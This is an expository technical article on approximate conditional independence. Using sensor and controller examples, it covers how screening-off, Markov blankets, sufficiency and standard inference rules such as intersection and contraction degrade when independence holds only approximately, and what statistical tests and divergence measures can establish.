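# Approximate conditional independence in models of agents: which conclusions survive when screening-off is not exact

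## Conditional independence and its uses in models of agents

Two quantities are independent if learning one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if the same holds for anyone who already knows the third. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer.

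Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use conditional independence to work out what they can safely ignore. Theories of agents (systems that take in information and act on it, such as animals, robots and arguably thermostats) also rely on it heavily. Theorists use it to separate an agent from its surroundings, to determine what an agent has to remember, and to define when two agents share a concept. They usually assume that the independence is exact, but in real systems it almost never is. Whether their conclusions still hold when it is only approximate is a mathematical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

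### A heating controller and its sensor

One example is a hallway heating controller whose only input is the reading from a sensor on the outer wall. The weather outside, X, is cold on half of all days and mild on the other half. The sensor's reading, Z, is correct nine times in ten. The controller's relay is a bit unreliable, so the heating, Y, comes on with probability 0.9 after a reading of "cold" and 0.1 after a reading of "mild".

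Weather and heating clearly depend on each other, since the heating runs on 82% of cold days and 18% of mild ones. But look only at days with a reading of "cold". Of those, 90% really are cold, the heating runs on 90%, and both are true on 81%, which is just 0.9 × 0.9. That product rule is the definition. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x and y, and for every z with positive probability. This is the form that Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, use. An equivalent form is often handier: P(y | x, z) = P(y | z), so that someone who has the reading can drop the weather from the calculation.

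In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this by saying that Z "screens off" X from Y. He held that if two events coincide more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. His example, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat together. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. So each is ill 17% of the time, and both are ill 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. But both fall ill with probability 0.64 = 0.8 × 0.8 on bad-food nights and 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.1 on other nights, so the food accounts for the whole correlation.

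Screening-off fails easily. If the actors also catch colds from each other's relatives, their illnesses stay correlated through the colds even once we know about the food. Coarsening a variable can also break screening-off. A variable with many values may screen off two events when a coarser version of it (just "hot" or "cold") does not.

Suppose now that sunlight warms the controller's wiring on mild days, and that this matters only when the sensor wrongly reads "cold": the heating then comes on half the time instead of nine times in ten. Of the days with a reading of "cold", the heating now runs on 86%. Days that are both cold and heated still make up 81% of these days, but the product rule would require 0.9 × 0.86, or 77.4%, so the sensor no longer screens off the weather from the heating.

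Direct sunlight on a thermostat can cause false readings, according to Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, a guide for householders. If the heating responds only to the reading, then the reading still screens off the heating from the weather exactly, even when it is false. Screening-off stops being exact when the weather also affects the heating by a route that bypasses the reading.

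### Dependence in bits

To say how badly the sunlit controller fails, one needs a scale. The usual one starts from entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, built his theory on:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit when its two states are equally likely. After the sensor reads "cold", the odds are 90 to 10 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

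Mutual information is the average size of that drop:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Weather and reading share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Weather and heating, in the controller without sun, share 0.32 bits, because the unreliable relay loses some of what the sensor picked up. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z, averaged over the values of Z:

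I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z)

It is zero exactly when Z screens off X from Y, which makes it the natural measure of leftover dependence. Without sun it is 0. With sun it is 0.031 bits. (This is an average over all days, and how much such a figure guarantees about any particular day is a separate problem.)

Conditioning on another variable can create dependence between two variables as well as reduce it. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, give the standard example, in which two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match. The mutual information between the coins is 0 bits, but it rises to 1 bit given the third variable, since anyone who knows whether the coins match can infer one coin's result from the other's.

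The remaining tool compares a true distribution P with somebody's model Q of it. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's measure, and the quantity that now bears their names, KL divergence, is the expected log-ratio between the two:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

If a forecaster always gives a 90% chance of cold in a place where half the days are cold, the forecast has a KL divergence of 0.74 bits from the truth. If 90% of days were cold and the forecast were always 50%, the divergence would be 0.53 bits. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that happens.

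The leftover dependence, I(X;Y|Z), is also a KL divergence. It equals D(P‖Q), where P is the true joint distribution and Q is P(z) · P(x|z) · P(y|z), the closest model in which Z screens off X from Y. So the 0.031 bits are also the average log-likelihood lost per day by modelling the sunlit controller as if the sensor were its only input.

### The boundary between agent and world

In 1988 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term "Markov blanket" for a set of variables B that screens off a variable V from everything else in the system:

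I(V ; all the rest | B) = 0

A variable's blanket is easy to find in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from the ones it directly depends on (its parents). Pearl and colleagues state that a blanket for V consists of V's parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. Suppose the controller's output and the boiler's fuel level together determine whether the radiator is warm. Then the controller's blanket consists of the sensor, the radiator and the fuel level. Nothing in the boiler acts on the controller, but the fuel level belongs in the blanket for the same reason as in the coin example. A cold radiator means that the heating is off or the tank is empty, so once someone knows the radiator is cold, learning about the fuel level also tells them something about the controller.

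Theorists who want to define where an agent stops often use a Markov blanket. The agent's interior depends on the outside world only through the blanket, which they interpret as the agent's senses and means of action. The best-known example is the free energy principle, a theory of living systems that began in neuroscience. Such a boundary is useful in practice because it lets a system act on local information, which Pearl and colleagues call "permission to ignore". But if sunlight affects a controller's wiring, the weather becomes a parent of the controller in the model's graph. An exact blanket must then include the weather, so it does little to separate the controller from its environment.

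### A summary of the past

An agent cannot store everything that has ever happened to it, so it matters what it can throw away. Statisticians met this problem first. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described their whole task as the reduction of data, and called a statistic (a number calculated from a sample) sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the parameter one wants to estimate. In modern notation, T is sufficient for a parameter θ if

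P(x | t, θ) = P(x | t)

or, for those willing to put probabilities on θ, if I(X;θ|T) = 0. The gloss in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* is "Know T, can forget X".

Suppose a technician estimates the sensor's error rate by checking it ten times against a good thermometer, and finds three errors. If the errors are independent, the count is sufficient for the error rate. Three errors can fall among ten checks in 120 orders, and given three errors, each order has probability 1/120 whatever the error rate is, so the order is no evidence about the error rate.

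Fisher also gave an example of a summary that loses information, and he calculated how much. The spread of a normal distribution can be estimated by averaging either the squared deviations or the absolute ones. The average squared deviation keeps all the relevant information, while the average absolute deviation needs 14% more observations to give an equally precise estimate.

The statistical idea of sufficiency applies to agents if the future takes the place of the parameter. *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (Dawid, 1979) treats both ordinary sufficiency and "prediction sufficiency" as forms of conditional independence. A memory M suffices for prediction if I(past; future | M) = 0. The requirement for action is a bit stronger, because M must screen off the past from the consequences of each action the agent might take, including whatever the agent is trying to achieve. An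 agent that keeps only such an M can choose as well as one with a complete record of the past.

M sometimes has to contain more than the latest reading. Suppose each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8 and depends on nothing earlier, and a controller observes it through our noisy sensor. After the readings "cold, cold", the probability that today is really cold is 96%, but after "mild, cold" it is 76%. The latest reading is the same in both cases, so it is not sufficient. The probability is sufficient, and the controller can update that one number each day and discard the readings.

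### A concept that explains what observations share

Two neighbouring houses have weather sensors of the same make, each right nine times in ten, with independent errors. The readings agree on 82% of days and have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but they are independent given the weather. The concept "the weather" therefore explains everything the two readings have in common. This is Reichenbach's common cause again, here serving as a concept.

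Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, build a theory of shared concepts on this. Their agents explain observations with latents, variables that nobody observes directly, and a latent Λ has to satisfy

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

The bias of a die makes a series of rolls conditionally independent, and the temperature of a gas does the same for the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. If each observation alone is also enough to recover the latent, they can prove that one agent's latent is a function of another's, which is a first step towards translation between minds. They have to allow for error because, by their own account, the interesting cases are usually approximate. They measure this error by KL divergence, which for two observations equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the dependence that remains after conditioning on the latent Λ.

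A suitable explanation may not always exist. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, and makes a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given the process, the two appear together with probability 0.8, whereas screening-off would require 0.64. The philosopher Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. His reply is reasonable if the principle is an empirical claim, but it does little to defend a principle that is supposed to follow from the meaning of "cause".

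### When the premise slips by ε

A theorem about exact independence has the form "if these leftover dependences are all zero, then that one is zero too," so it does not apply to a system in which they are 0.031 bits. Kenig (2023) points out in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* that when programs learn networks from data, the independences they find normally hold to a large degree but not exactly. We therefore need to know how far off the conclusion can be when each premise is off by at most some small ε.

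The best case is proportional degradation, in which the error in the conclusion is at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the premises. Kenig has a simple example: if A is independent of B, and B screens off A from C, then A is independent of C. The approximate version takes one line,

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B,C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B)

where the equality is the chain rule, a basic identity of information theory. The multiple here is 1. If the hallway sensor were nearly dead, so that its reading shared only 0.01 bits with the weather, and the sunlit wiring leaked 0.031 bits, then weather and heating could share at most 0.041 bits.

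In faster-than-proportional degradation, the error in the conclusion still vanishes along with the errors in the premises, but no fixed multiple of those errors bounds it. For example, when a weather sensor is wrong once in a thousand readings, a reading leaves 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about the weather, about 11 times the error rate. At one error in a million, the uncertainty is about 21 times the error rate, and the ratio grows without limit as the sensor improves. Kenig and Suciu proved that some inferences from one set of independences to another also have no finite multiple, even though every inference that is valid for all distributions holds "in the limit".

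Breakdown means that the error in the conclusion stays large however small the errors in the premises become. Under the standard intersection rule, if each of two variables is irrelevant to a third once the other is known, then the pair is irrelevant to the third. Suppose the house has two sensors, each wrong one day in a thousand, independently of the other. Once either reading is known, the other adds at most 0.0114 bits of information about the weather, so the rule's premises nearly hold. Applying the rule would make the weather independent of the two sensors together, but they carry at least 0.988 of its 1 bit. More accurate sensors increase the error in the conclusion even as they reduce the errors in the premises.

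Kenig proved that no finite multiple makes this rule hold approximately. The guarantee "in the limit" does not cover it either, because that guarantee is for rules valid for all distributions, and this one requires every combination of values to have positive probability. The two sensors meet that requirement except when their error rate is zero.

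## Measuring how far independence fails

To tell how badly a conclusion degrades, we have to measure the error in its premises. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) measures the dependence that remains between X and Y given Z, and it limits the error in any probability calculated by assuming independence. But it is an average over the values of Z, so it can be as low as 0.001 bits even if independence fails completely at some of those values.

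### The nearest distribution with exact screening-off

To see why the leftover dependence is the KL divergence from the truth to the closest model with exact screening-off, take any such model Q. It must have the form q(z) · q(x|z) · q(y|z), and the modeller is free to choose the three factors. The log-ratio between the true distribution P and such a model splits into four parts:

log (P/Q) = log [p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z))] + log [p(z)/q(z)] + log [p(x|z)/q(x|z)] + log [p(y|z)/q(y|z)]

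Now average over P. The first part becomes I(X;Y|Z), which does not depend on Q at all. The other three become KL divergences. These are never negative, and they all vanish if the modeller copies the three factors from the truth. So

min D(P‖Q) = I(X;Y|Z)

where the minimum is over every Q with exact screening-off. Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, give a proof along these lines. They also found that the identity is special to ordinary probability: some quantum states have little conditional mutual information and are still much further than that from any state with the exact property.

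*Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) notes that the dependence remaining between X and Y given Z is also the smallest average loss in log-likelihood from predicting Y using Z alone instead of both X and Z.

### From nats to percentage points

Few people have a feel for a hundredth of a nat. Total variation distance is easier to interpret, because it is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, list it in the form 2·TV² ≤ KL, with KL in nats. Sutter (2018), in *Approximate quantum Markov chains*, applies it to leftover dependence. If I(X;Y|Z) = ε nats, then

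TV(P,Q) ≤ √(ε/2)

For ε = 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits), the right-hand side is 0.0707, so treating the screening-off as exact gives an error of at most about 7 percentage points in the probability of any event involving X, Y and Z.

The error sometimes nearly reaches that allowance. Two fair coins that match on 57% of tosses have 0.0098 nats of mutual information, and anyone who assumes they are independent will put the chance of a match at 50%, which is 7 points too low. Because of the square root, reducing the guaranteed maximum error from 7 points to 0.7 requires a hundredfold cut in mutual information. In the terms used earlier, this is faster-than-proportional degradation.

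The true error is often well below the limit given by Pinsker's inequality. For the sunlit controller, 0.031 bits gives a limit of 10.4 points, while the actual total variation is 3.6. Above 2 nats the inequality is useless because the limit exceeds 100 points. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) discusses as a counterpart to Pinsker's, gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε)), a limit that never exceeds 1. It is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.6 nats.

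Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) point out in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* that the model built from the true conditional probabilities need not be the nearest one with exact screening-off under measures other than KL divergence. For the controller, that model is 3.6 points from the truth in total variation, but another model with exact screening-off is only 2.2 points away. In this second model, 94.4% of days with a "cold" reading are cold, and the heating runs on 90% of days with that reading, whatever the weather.

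### Averages hide rare failures

On mild days when the sensor wrongly reads "cold", the controller's heating is off half the time. The model with exact screening-off gives 14%. The error on those days is much larger than 3.6 points, but they make up only 5% of all days.

Nothing limits how far this can go. Suppose Z contains a flag that is on with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. While the flag is off, X and Y are independent strings of 1,000 random bits. While it is on, they are the same string. The leftover dependence is

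2⁻²⁰ × 1,000 ≈ 0.00095 bits

Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in any probability to 1.8 percentage points, and the actual total variation distance is about one in a million. But whenever the flag is on, X determines Y, and the model with exact screening-off assigns the observed pair a probability 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times too small. In a system that produces one observation a second, the flag would be on about once every twelve days.

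The average still limits how often large dependence can occur. Leftover dependence is never negative, so if its average is ε, it can exceed a level t in at most a fraction ε/t of cases (Markov's inequality). An average of 0.001 bits means that at most 1% of cases have more than 0.1 bits. For 1,000 bits the limit is about one case in a million, which the flag reaches exactly. The average is less sensitive to failures of independence when the variables are smaller. If X and Y were single bits, the same flag would add only a millionth of a bit to the average, even though independence would be just as false while the flag was on.

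### What each measure leaves out

The two examples give very different results depending on the scale used. Each row below compares the true distribution with the model built from that distribution's conditional probabilities.

| Measure | Sunlit controller | Rare flag |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, truth to model | 0.031 bits | 0.00095 bits |
| KL divergence, model to truth | 0.026 bits | infinite |
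| Total variation | 0.036 | 0.00000095 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.098 | 0.0014 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0069 bits | 0.00000095 bits |
| Largest log-ratio of truth to model | 1.8 bits | 1,000 bits |

KL divergence from truth to model is large when things happen that the model gives very low probability. It barely changes when the model gives probability to things that never happen, but the reverse divergence is very sensitive to that mistake. When the flag is on, X and Y never differ, but the model gives some probability to their differing, so the reverse divergence is infinite however rarely the flag comes on.

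Total variation measures how much probability is misplaced, but not how it is distributed. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten outcomes. One distribution puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, while a second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both are at total variation 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693 nats. For the same reason, total variation rates the flag about a thousand times lower than KL divergence does, since it depends on how often the model fails and hardly at all on how badly. Unlike KL divergence, though, total variation directly limits the error in the expected value of any bounded payoff, which makes it useful for assessing losses in decisions.

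The Hellinger distance between P and Q is H = √(Σ(√P − √Q)²). It is symmetric and always finite, and 1 − H²/2 multiplies across independent repetitions. Gibbs and Su list the bounds H²/2 ≤ TV ≤ H, so Hellinger distance goes to zero exactly when total variation does, though possibly at a different rate.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (Dorent, Golland and Wells, 2025) uses the fact that it never exceeds log 2, or 1 bit, even where KL divergence is infinite. This bound makes it stable, but it also means that a model's probability can be wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ while the divergence is at most 1 bit. The choice of divergence also affects which theorems hold, since one theorem about shared concepts fails for errors measured in KL divergence but holds for errors measured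 in Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Worst-case measures, such as the largest log-ratio, do not weight outcomes by how often they occur. They therefore capture large discrepancies even in rare cases, but they are hard to use because one outcome that nobody has ever observed can determine the whole value. Gibbs and Su compare a uniform distribution on n outcomes with a uniform distribution on n − 1 of them. The total variation is 1/n, which is negligible for large n, but the separation distance, a worst-case measure, is at its maximum of 1 for every n.

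### Parity

All these measures compare whole distributions. Checking variables in pairs instead, as one might in a large system, can give completely wrong results.

Toss n fair coins and let Y be 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise. Any n − 1 of the coins give no information about Y, because the remaining coin is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even, but all n together determine Y. With twenty coins, the mutual information between Y and any group of one to nineteen coins is exactly zero bits, while between Y and all twenty it is 1 bit, which is all the information in Y.

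A proposed boundary around an agent could fail in this way. Every internal variable might be independent of every external one, given the boundary, while the internal variables jointly reveal something about the outside. This is breakdown in its purest form, since the errors in the pairwise premises are not merely small but zero. The chain rule gives a correct procedure, which is to add the variables one at a time and condition on all the earlier ones:

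I(Y; X₁,…,Xₙ | Z) = Σ I(Y; Xᵢ | Z, X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁)

In the parity example, the whole bit is in the last term. That term is hard to estimate because it conditions on 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of values, more than half a million for twenty coins, and a reliable estimate needs data on a substantial fraction of them.

### Interventions

Leftover dependence that is small under the usual conditions can be large under others. If an experimenter switches the flag on permanently, for example, it rises from 0.00095 bits to 1,000 bits.

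If an intervention changes how often each value of Z occurs but not the joint distribution of X and Y given Z, the new leftover dependence is at most the old one times the largest factor by which the intervention raises the probability of any value of Z. For the flag, this factor is 2²⁰, and the leftover dependence grows by exactly that factor. If the intervention produces a value of Z that never occurred before, the factor is infinite, so the old measurement can't be used to bound the new dependence.

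Intervening on X can be just as disruptive, even without a rare flag. Suppose Y always equals X, a fair coin, and Z is a copy of X that is wrong once in a thousand times. In observational data, the leftover dependence is only 0.0114 bits, so Z nearly screens off X from Y, but only because X rarely differs from Z. If an experimenter instead sets X at random, independently of Z, Y still equals X but Z carries no information about either, and the leftover dependence rises to 1 bit.

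### What data can establish

So far the distribution was known. In practice people have samples, and then it can be impossible to tell whether screening-off holds at all.

A statistical test takes n observations and either raises an alarm ("X and Y are dependent given Z") or does not. A good test has a low false-alarm rate when Z screens off X from Y and a high detection rate when it does not. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can guarantee both when Z is continuous. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution with a density in which screening-off holds, then its detection rate is at most 5% for every such distribution in which screening-off fails, whatever the sample size. The test therefore detects dependence no better than an alarm that ignores the data and goes off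 5% of the time.

This is because a continuous variable can carry information in digits too late to noticeably affect its size. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X and Y are each the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate noise. X and Y look strongly dependent and Z looks irrelevant, but Z screens them off exactly. Shah and Peters's proof applies the same idea to any distribution in which screening-off fails, by writing the digits of X into very late digits of Z. Z hardly changes in size, but X can now be recovered from it and so adds no further information about Y. A test that reports a failure of screening-off on the original data will do so about as often on the altered data, where screening-off holds.

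Departures from screening-off can be undetectable even when they are not small. Shah and Peters exhibit a distribution whose total variation distance from every distribution with exact screening-off is at least 1/24, about 4 percentage points, and the theorem still covers it. Each hiding place gives a distribution far from the original, but a tester who does not know the hiding place faces a mixture of these distributions, and such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to the original.

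The same trick can make dependence look like independence. Let X and Y be fair coins that match when the thirtieth digit of Z is even and differ when it is odd. The leftover dependence is a full bit, but anyone who reads Z to only twenty-nine digits sees two unrelated coins. More generally, Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* that if Z is continuous and measurements have finite precision, no test can tell conditional independence from dependence in the long run for all distributions.

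None of this applies when Z has a limited number of values, because one can then test for ordinary independence within each value, but the test still needs enough data. Suppose each variable has d values. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (2020) analyses the obvious method of computing the leftover dependence of the observed frequencies, and finds that around d³/ε observations are enough to tell zero from at least ε, up to logarithmic factors. Seyfried and colleagues reduce this to around d^(7/4)/ε. For d = 100, this lowers the factor multiplying 1/ε from 1,000,000 to about 3,000. Their guarantee covers only those two cases, so a system with a leftover dependence of ε/2 may pass or fail. Even a large sample can also miss a rare value. There is a 91% chance that 100,000 observations of the flagged system include none with the flag on.

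For continuous Z, a usable test needs an assumption. Several are available:

- **The distribution of X given Z is known**, for instance because an experimenter randomised X. The tester can then draw fresh values of X and see whether the real ones are more closely related to Y.
- **The distributions of X and Y change slowly with Z.** The tester groups observations with similar Z, shuffles X within each group, and checks whether shuffling weakens the association with Y. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, proved that even groups of two cost at most a constant loss of power if the joint distribution of X and Y is smooth in Z.
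- **An order-preserving relation holds**, the assumption behind *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025).
- **Regression works well.** Shah and Peters predict X from Z and Y from Z, multiply the two prediction errors for each observation, and check whether the products average to zero. Apart from some technical conditions, this requires the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n.

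The regression test can miss dependence because it uses only the average product of the prediction errors. If X and Y are positively related for half the values of Z and equally negatively related for the other half, the products cancel. Weighting the products differently for different values of Z can fix this, but He and colleagues found that choosing the weights to improve detection also tends to produce more false alarms. They attribute the false alarms to errors in the regressions, which leave some of Z's influence in both sets of prediction errors and make them look related.

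Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the one in Shah and Peters's theorem: for each distribution with exact screening-off, the false-alarm rate eventually settles at 5% or below, with no limit on how long this takes. Researchers had twice published arguments that a test with this guarantee could also detect every dependence in the long run, but both arguments had gaps. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test exists, because for any candidate there are dependent distributions on which its long-run detection rate stays arbitrarily close to 5%. Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects all dependence above a threshold fixed in advance, although no sample size is large enough for every distribution. This test suits the study of approximate screening-off, where the question is whether the dependence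 is large rather than whether it is exactly zero.

Estimating the amount of dependence has the same limits. Dorent and colleagues train a classifier to tell real pairs (X, Y) from scrambled ones and convert its success into a lower bound on mutual information. This bound can show that X and Y are dependent but not that they are nearly independent, since a low value may just mean the classifier is poor. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) get reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, provided that a few hidden dimensions account for all the dependence. Their procedure repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, corrects for the trend, and flags results that do not stabilize.

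Both methods estimate ordinary mutual information, but leftover dependence is the difference between two such quantities, I(X;Y,Z) − I(X;Z), and their errors can add up. If each estimate is within 0.05 bits of the true value, the difference may be off by up to 0.1 bits, which is three times the leftover dependence of the sunlit controller.

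## Which inferences about independence survive small errors

Testing every independence in a large system is impractical, so theorists usually test or assume a few and infer the rest. They mostly use five standard rules:

- Symmetry: if Z screens off X from Y, then Z screens off Y from X.
- Decomposition: if Z screens off X from the pair (Y, W), then Z screens off X from Y alone.
- Weak union: if Z screens off X from the pair (Y, W), then Z and W together screen off X from Y.
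- Contraction: if Z screens off X from Y, and Z and Y together screen off X from W, then Z screens off X from the pair (Y, W).
- Intersection: if Z and W together screen off X from Y, and Z and Y together screen off X from W, then Z screens off X from the pair (Y, W).

Kenig restates the first four with errors. Symmetry is immediate, because leftover dependence is the same in both directions. The other three follow from the chain rule, which splits the dependence on a pair in either order:

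I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z) = I(X;W|Z) + I(X;Y|W,Z)

No term in the chain rule for mutual information is negative, so if I(X;Y,W|Z) is at most ε, then so are I(X;Y|Z) (decomposition) and I(X;Y|W,Z) (weak union). Neither rule adds any error. In contraction, the premises concern I(X;Y|Z) and I(X;W|Y,Z), which add up to I(X;Y,W|Z), so the error in the conclusion is exactly the sum of their errors. Suppose the sensor reading screens off the weather from the heating except for 0.031 bits, and the reading and the heating together screen off the weather from the radiator except for 0.02 bits. Then the reading screens off the weather from the heating and radiator together except for 0.051 bits.

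If a long derivation uses only these four rules, the error in its conclusion therefore grows in proportion to the errors in its premises, though a premise's error counts each time the premise is used.

### Intersection

In the earlier example of intersection breaking down, two sensors each misread the weather one day in a thousand. If X is the weather and Y and W are the readings, then

I(X;Y|W) = I(X;W|Y) = 0.0094 bits, but I(X;Y,W) = 0.998 bits

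The error in the conclusion is 53 times the sum of the errors in the premises. When one reading in a million is wrong, it is about 26,000 times the sum.

The exact rule requires every combination of values to have positive probability. Its premises then give P(x|y) = P(x|y,w) = P(x|w) for every y and w. Because P(x|y) equals P(x|w) for every choice of y and w, neither can vary with y or w, so X is independent of the pair (Y, W).

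The sensors meet that requirement, but their readings disagree on only 0.2% of days. On those days the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, whereas the odds that either reading alone is correct are 999 to 1. The equation P(x|y,w) = P(x|w) is therefore badly wrong on those days, which contribute 0.0080 of the 0.0094 bits. The premise looks nearly true only because such days are rare.

Intersection becomes usable if no combination of Y and W values is rare. Suppose every pair (y, w) has probability at least m, and each premise has an error of at most ε nats. Each premise's error at any one pair is then at most ε/m nats. By Pinsker's inequality, P(x|y,w) is within √(ε/(2m)) of both P(x|w) and P(x|y) in total variation. Four such steps lead from any pair to any other, so learning Y and W can shift the probability of an event about X by at most 4√(ε/(2m)). With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001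 nats, that is 9 percentage points. For the sensors, ε/m is 6.5, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Better sensors make the bound even larger, because m shrinks faster than ε.

A Markov network is an undirected graph, commonly built by drawing a line between two variables unless all the other variables screen them off from each other. If every combination of values has positive probability and these independences are exact, then any set of variables whose removal disconnects two parts of the graph also screens off those parts from each other. The proof uses the intersection property, and Kenig concludes that there is no guarantee for such sets when the original independences are approximate.

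Suppose a program applies this method to the weather and the two sensors, ignoring any dependence below 0.01 bits. It finds 0.0094 bits between the weather and each sensor once the other sensor is known, and none between the sensors once the weather is known. It therefore draws no lines, although the three variables agree on 99.8% of days. Either sensor alone is nearly a Markov blanket for the weather, so approximate blankets need not be unique.

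### Inferences that have a finite multiple

Intersection is valid only for some distributions, so one might expect inferences that are valid for all distributions to behave better. Kenig and Suciu studied these, partly because database programs often discover rules such as "the postcode determines the city" that have a few exceptions. They call proportional degradation an "approximate implication" and write it as a linear inequality

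error in the conclusion ≤ λ · (sum of the errors in the premises)

where λ is a finite number that works for every distribution. The error of an independence is its leftover dependence, and the error of "X determines Y" is H(Y|X). An approximate implication always gives the exact one, because zero errors on the right force a zero on the left. The converse is the hard part, and it depends on the premises.

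The multiple is modest if each premise either mentions every variable in the system or has the form "X determines Y". Kenig and Suciu proved that every valid inference from such premises has a multiple of at most n²/4, where n is the number of variables. If the conclusion also has the form "X determines Y", the multiple is 1. Kenig later lowered the general bound to the number of variables on the smaller side of the concluded independence, which is at most n/2, so the limit for twenty variables fell from 100 to 10. The smaller bound also holds for premises that involve no conditioning.

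A much larger class of inferences follows from Shannon's basic inequalities, which state that entropies, conditional entropies and leftover dependences are never negative. For each of these inferences, the error in the conclusion is at most a finite multiple of the total error in the premises, but the proven bound on that multiple is (2ⁿ)! for n variables, or about 21 trillion for four. Kenig and Suciu also give an inference that needs a multiple of 3, but the true worst case is unknown.

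The multiple exists because Shannon's inequalities are a finite set of linear constraints, so the region they allow has flat sides. If one linear quantity is zero wherever certain others are all zero in such a region, linear programming gives fixed multipliers that bound it in terms of the others. For up to three variables, every point in the region Shannon's inequalities allow is either an achievable set of entropies or a limit of achievable ones. For four or more variables, the region of achievable entropies also has curved sides.

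Kenig and Suciu illustrate the effect of a curved boundary with the region where x and z are non-negative and y² ≤ xz. If x is 0, then y must be 0. But with z = 1, y can be 0.1 when x is 0.01, and 0.01 when x is 0.0001. The ratio of y to x can grow without limit as both shrink.

The rules cannot all be checked one by one, because no finite set of rules generates every valid inference about conditional independence. Kenig recounts that Milan Studený proved this in 1990, and that Li proved in 2023 that no algorithm can decide in general whether an inference is valid.

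### Four variables with no finite multiple

In every distribution, if A screens off C from D, B screens off C from D, A is independent of B, and D screens off B from C, then C is independent of D. Kenig and Suciu tested this inference on a family of distributions adapted from earlier work, with a small parameter ε. In this family, A and B are independent bits. A is 1 with probability 2ε, and B is 1 with probability 1/2. C is 1 exactly when A is 1 and B is 0, and D is 1 exactly when A is 0 and B is 1.

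The first two premises hold exactly, because knowing either A or B makes C or D constant. The third holds by construction. Only the last premise fails to hold exactly. Its error, I(B;C|D), is proportional to ε², while the error in the conclusion, I(C;D), is close to ε. For ε = 0.01, these errors are 0.00029 and 0.0098 bits, a ratio of 34. For ε = 0.001, the ratio is 346. The ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the premise's error bounds the conclusion's error across the whole family.

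This is still far milder than what happens with intersection, because the error in the conclusion goes to zero. An inequality that Kenig and Suciu derive from work by the mathematician František Matúš limits it. For every whole number k ≥ 1,

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + (k+3)/2 · I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + (k+1)/2 · I(B;C|D) + (1/k) · I(B;D|C)

The last term does not involve a premise. A large k makes it small but increases the coefficients on the errors in two of the premises. In the family above, B is a single bit, so the last term is at most 1/k. For ε = 0.01, the best choice is k = 83, which gives a bound of 0.024 bits, about two and a half times the true value. If η is the error in the one imperfect premise, the best bound is roughly √(2η), so it degrades faster than proportionally.

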